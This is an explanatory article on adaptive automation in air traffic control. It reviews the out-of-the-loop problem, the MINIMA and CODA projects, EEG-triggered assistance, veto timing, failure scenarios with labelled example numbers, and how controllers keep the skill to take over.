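People who supervise a machine can lose track of what it is doing and then struggle when they have to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In *State of the Art report*, Berberian (2016) reviewed the research for MINIMA, a SESAR project on how monitoring harms controllers' performance. He gives three possible causes: attention drops, the machine's workings are hard to see, and manual skills fade. Much of the evidence comes from settings outside air traffic control, such as aircraft cockpits and nuclear power plants. He also notes that the problem is hard to measure except when people have to take over.

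Each cause needs a different remedy. A controller whose attention has dropped needs something to do, while one who cannot tell why the machine descended a flight needs a better display. Berberian concludes that falling attention is one of the main causes, and that attention level could serve as a measure of the whole problem. This measure is convenient because brain and eye signals can track attention. But an attentive controller who misunderstands the machine would score well on it despite also being out of the loop.

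MINIMA studied a highly automated approach area, in which arriving aircraft follow flight paths with fixed times. According to CORDIS, a person still had to watch because nobody could guarantee that the automation would resolve every conflict or that every aircraft would keep to its path precisely enough.

As a countermeasure, the project planned to monitor controllers' attention continuously and return tasks to them when their attention fell, even if the machine could do those tasks well. It also planned displays that would direct attention to what matters. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, combined eye tracking with electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp.

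*Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* describes an experiment with this kind of traffic, hosted by the University of Bologna, one of MINIMA's partners. Fourteen controllers from the Italian provider ENAV, all men and on average 45 years old, worked a simulated approach area at two levels of automation while the researchers recorded their EEG. At the lower level, the controllers had to do most tasks by hand.

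*A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, a 2020 review, reports that controllers in two studies performed better when the system adjusted its help to their brain activity. This is encouraging, but good performance while the automation works does not show that a controller can take over when it stops.

Brain signals can also trigger an increase in automation. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, twelve student controllers in Toulouse handled simulated traffic with and without automated help that switched on when their measured workload was high. The help came on mostly in demanding periods and reduced their workload.

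### How CODA decides when to take over work

The SESAR project CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant), which ran from September 2023 to February 2026, tried to predict overload and move work to an assistant before it occurred. Veyrié and colleagues describe a design with three modes:

- In Manual mode, the assistant only monitors and informs.
- In Proactive-Light mode, it recommends taking over a task, and the controller has to approve.
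- In Proactive-Strong mode, it notifies the controller and takes over the task unless the controller vetoes this within a short time.

The design limits the assistant to tasks that do not affect separation, such as preparing a change of transponder code. The limit also depends on a task's purpose, so the assistant may suggest a direct route to shorten a flight but not to avoid a conflict. Any flight in a suspected conflict stays with the controller.

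Three indices determine the mode: traffic, routine tasks and the controller's mental state. CODA rates each as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and for the near future, and combines the two ratings:

Score = (weight of the present × current rating) + (weight of the future × predicted rating)

The two weights add up to 1, and the highest of the three scores counts. Suppose the weights are equal, and traffic is medium now but likely to be high soon. Its score is 2.5. If the threshold for Proactive-Light is 2.3 and the score stays above it long enough, the assistant starts making recommendations. It returns to Manual only when the score falls to a lower threshold, say 1.8, so that small changes do not make it switch back and forth. (The weights and thresholds in this example are invented.)

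As written, the formula lets fatigue alone raise the score, even in light traffic. The assistant would then take work from a drowsy controller on a quiet night, whereas MINIMA would have given that controller more. Elsewhere, Veyrié and colleagues expect mental state to count only when traffic or tasks are also demanding, which is safer. A provider would have to build this condition into the software.

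CODA allows Proactive-Strong only when it has a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state, and drops to a lower mode if it loses that estimate. This is cautious, but if an electrode comes loose during a traffic peak, the controller suddenly has to approve tasks that the assistant had been taking over by itself.

The thresholds also depend heavily on opinion. Marsman, Lingam and colleagues, in *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, drew on the literature and interviews with operational experts for their adaptation strategies. The project later collected 215 judgements from its partners, students and expert controllers on whether automation should rise, fall or stay the same in given situations. Those judgements show what people consider sensible, but not at what point help from automation prevents mistakes.

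### What CODA's final simulation tested

*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes the final simulation, held in Madrid in March 2025. Four controllers handled realistic traffic and spoke by radio to people playing the pilots. Traffic rose gradually in one scenario, fell in another, and had two sharp peaks in the third. Yellow circles marked the flights under the assistant's control.

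| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Vigilance and situation awareness | Better |
| Stress and fatigue | Lower |
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Conflicts during peak traffic | Fewer |
| Flights handled | No measurable effect |
| Predictions of workload and fatigue | Reasonably good |
| Predictions of stress and vigilance | Less accurate |

Bonelli attributes the workload result partly to learning the system and partly to monitoring the assistant's flights, but a CODA news item lists workload among the improvements. Bonelli's more cautious account is the better guide, although four people are too few to settle whether workload improved.

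For technical reasons, the prototype also departed from the published design by assigning the assistant whole flights rather than individual non-critical tasks. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about delegating a task such as assigning a transponder code, and more about sharing a sector, as Maastricht plans to do. All three scenarios varied the traffic and none included a failure of the assistant, so the simulation does not show how controllers would cope with one.

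Bonelli describes the effect on "teaming" as generally positive, and measures it by combining the controller's mental state, the interaction with the assistant, and the results. Veyrié and colleagues are more cautious, treating human–AI teaming as a design goal rather than something CODA has achieved, and noting that the idea remains partly aspirational in aviation. Their caution seems right, because an assistant that takes over flights at suitable moments may be useful, but that alone doesn't make it a colleague who notices the controller's mistakes.

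### Three ways to trigger a change

Researchers call automation "adaptive" when the system starts a change in who does what, and "adaptable" when the human does. CODA is a hybrid because the assistant can propose or start a change and the controller can reject it. A provider could also use a fixed rule set before the shift.

| Trigger | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
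| The controller | The controller takes back a flight before a complicated climb | Uses knowledge that the system lacks | Takes effort when the controller is busy, and a controller who is out of the loop may not see the need |
| The system | CODA predicts a traffic peak and offers help | Can act before the controller notices a problem | Depends on good predictions, and may surprise the controller |
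| A fixed rule | The machine handles a sector only at night and below a certain number of flights | Everyone knows when the change will come, so the provider can plan staffing | Ignores differences between people and situations |

These triggers suit different decisions. A fixed rule is best for giving the machine more authority, because that is never urgent and the provider can include the rule in its safety assessment. The system should raise the alert when it approaches its limit, since it may be the first to have the relevant data. The controller should always be able to take flights back, which was also one of the strongest wishes in the Swedish survey.

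Controllers also need time to respond to a change the system starts. At CODA's third workshop, two expert controllers rejected a five-second veto period as much too short. They considered ten seconds better and fifteen better still. They also wanted to see mode changes about five minutes ahead, because they plan that far in advance. These figures reflect two people's opinions of a prototype, so a provider should use them as starting values for its own trials.

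### Asking a question before handing over a flight

The Reduced Autonomy Workspace, a design approach from Linköping University in Sweden, covers cases where the automation needs only a decision from the controller and can then continue handling the flight.

Its main example is a conflict between two aircraft at the same level. The machine finds that the best solution is to turn one aircraft slightly right, but this would take it too close to the next sector without that sector's permission. Turning it left instead would be safe but would make the route longer. The machine therefore prompts the controller to decide whether permission is worth requesting. It presents the choice as a shorter route against a boundary rule, so the controller does not have to work through headings and distances first.

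Timing is the other part of the design. The machine calculates when it needs an answer, allows a fixed minimum time for the controller to think, and looks for a quiet moment to ask before then. If it finds none, or the controller doesn't answer, it turns the aircraft left. Missing a question wastes some fuel but does not endanger anyone.

This solves the problem of an unanswered suggestion only where the machine has a safe second choice. The designers intend it for non-critical situations and leave emergencies to alarms and backup procedures. It also requires the machine to estimate how busy the controller is. The designers ran a scripted scenario in a traffic simulator and analysed each step on a timeline. They did not test whether controllers answered in time, so the evidence is weaker than for CODA, which was tested with controllers in a simulator. Returning control to the controller from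 the Master Plan's level 4 is still a requirement for systems that nobody has built.

### When the automation stops with twice the usual traffic

The numbers in this example are invented. A controller normally has 12 aircraft in the sector at once. Each stays for 15 minutes and needs one minute of the controller's work in that time, so 12 aircraft take up 80% of the controller's time and 15 take up all of it. With automation, the controller supervises 24 aircraft, and an average of 1.6 enter the sector and 1.6 leave each minute.

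If the automation stops without warning, the controller has 96 seconds of work to do every minute. Neighbouring sectors can stop sending flights, but suppose flights already within five minutes of the boundary must still enter. The number of aircraft then stays at 24 for five minutes before falling by 1.6 a minute. It reaches 15 after more than ten minutes, and by then the controller is almost five minutes behind.

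A warning helps if the neighbouring sectors get it immediately:

| Warning before the automation stops | Aircraft at that moment | Work per minute | Share of the controller's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 seconds | 160% |
| 5 minutes | 24 | 96 seconds | 160% |
| 7.5 minutes | 20 | 80 seconds | 133% |
| 10 minutes | 16 | 64 seconds | 107% |
| 12.5 minutes | 12 | 48 seconds | 80% |

Five minutes' warning gives the controller time to study the flights but doesn't reduce their number. The preview that CODA's controllers wanted might therefore be long enough for planning but too short to reduce traffic.

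The real situation could be worse, because the example assumes that the controller already knows all 24 flights and works at normal speed. Twelve level overflights are much easier to handle than twelve climbing departures, so a provider has to find the limit for each sector in its own simulator.

The provider could also split the sector between two teams. With 12 aircraft each, they would be back at the normal load, apart from the extra coordination. But the second team has to be nearby and needs time to learn the traffic. A provider that relies on this cannot also count the second team as a staff saving.

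Automation can make the first minutes after the controller takes over easier if it keeps the traffic in good order while it is working. ARGOS, for example, has to plan its flights so that they stay apart for the next eight minutes. If it stopped, most of them should be free of conflicts with each other for a while, unless the plan depended on a clearance ARGOS had not yet sent.

### Procedures for different disturbances

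SHAPE asked whether controllers could diagnose a fault and limit its effects. With 24 aircraft on the screen, they need to limit the effects first and leave most of the diagnosis to engineers. A provider could apply this to three kinds of disturbance:

| Disturbance | What the controller notices | First steps | What the provider has to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system approaches its limit | An alert with the reason and the time left | Take back flights in small groups, the most urgent first | An order for returning flights, and a safe default if nobody answers |
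| The system stops suddenly | An alarm | Separate any aircraft in conflict, then stop new flights from entering | Agreements with neighbouring sectors, and a second team |
| The system continues with wrong data | An odd clearance, or nothing at all | Take back the affected flights | A separate check on the data, and permission to switch the system off without asking |

Wrong data is the hardest case because the controller has to suspect a fault before any procedure can begin. Controllers are unlikely to watch the flights handled by automation if they are not expected to, so an independent check is essential.

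In all three cases, the controller needs to know what the machine has already done. Under CODA's design, a controller can cancel a task until the assistant starts to carry it out. After that, a controller who takes the task back must deal with the consequences by normal procedures. A partly completed set of clearances would create the same problem. If the machine has told one aircraft to descend but failed before stopping another's climb, a controller who sees only the original plan could make the situation worse. The screen should therefore show which clearances the machine has sent, which of those pilots have accepted, and which were never sent.

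SHAPE's advice to practise failures applies here too. The exercises should use the traffic levels that the automation makes possible and come without warning, because a controller who knows when to expect a failure will study every flight beforehand.

### Keeping the skill to take over

CORDIS describes skill loss as a long-term effect of monitoring. The loss is hard to notice while the automation works, because controllers seldom use the skills they are losing. They may still know the rules for solving a conflict but take longer to spot one, or need several attempts at a clearance they once gave without thinking.

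Providers have three main remedies, and each preserves different skills:

- Simulator training can cover rare failures, but controllers know that no real aircraft are at risk.
- Regular shifts without the tool keep everyday skills in use, but the provider has to accept less traffic during those shifts.
- Leaving part of the work with controllers gives them daily practice, but only in that part.

How well the last remedy works depends on which tasks controllers keep. MINIMA's method of returning tasks to controllers could help, but if they get back only routine tasks, they will not practise resolving conflicts. CODA's design leaves conflicts to the controller. Maastricht's plan to keep complex flights under human control should also preserve controllers' skill at resolving conflicts, at least until automation takes over more complicated traffic.

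The case for these remedies rests more on argument than on evidence. Controllers at CODA's workshops recommended using the assistant in moderation to keep their skills, which is sensible advice from experienced people but not a measurement. CODA's final simulation lasted five days, which is too short to test that advice because skills fade over months or years.

A provider could gather better evidence by testing controllers with an unannounced failure in the simulator before it introduces the tool, and with similar failures after six and twelve months. It could record how long they take to find the most urgent conflict and how many conflicts they miss. If one group also worked regular shifts without the tool, the provider could see whether those shifts affected the results.

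Even the best training cannot help controllers retain an ability they never had, such as handling 24 aircraft by hand when their limit before automation was 12. For traffic above the old limit, the provider needs a tested way to reduce the number of flights in time, or it should not allow that much traffic.
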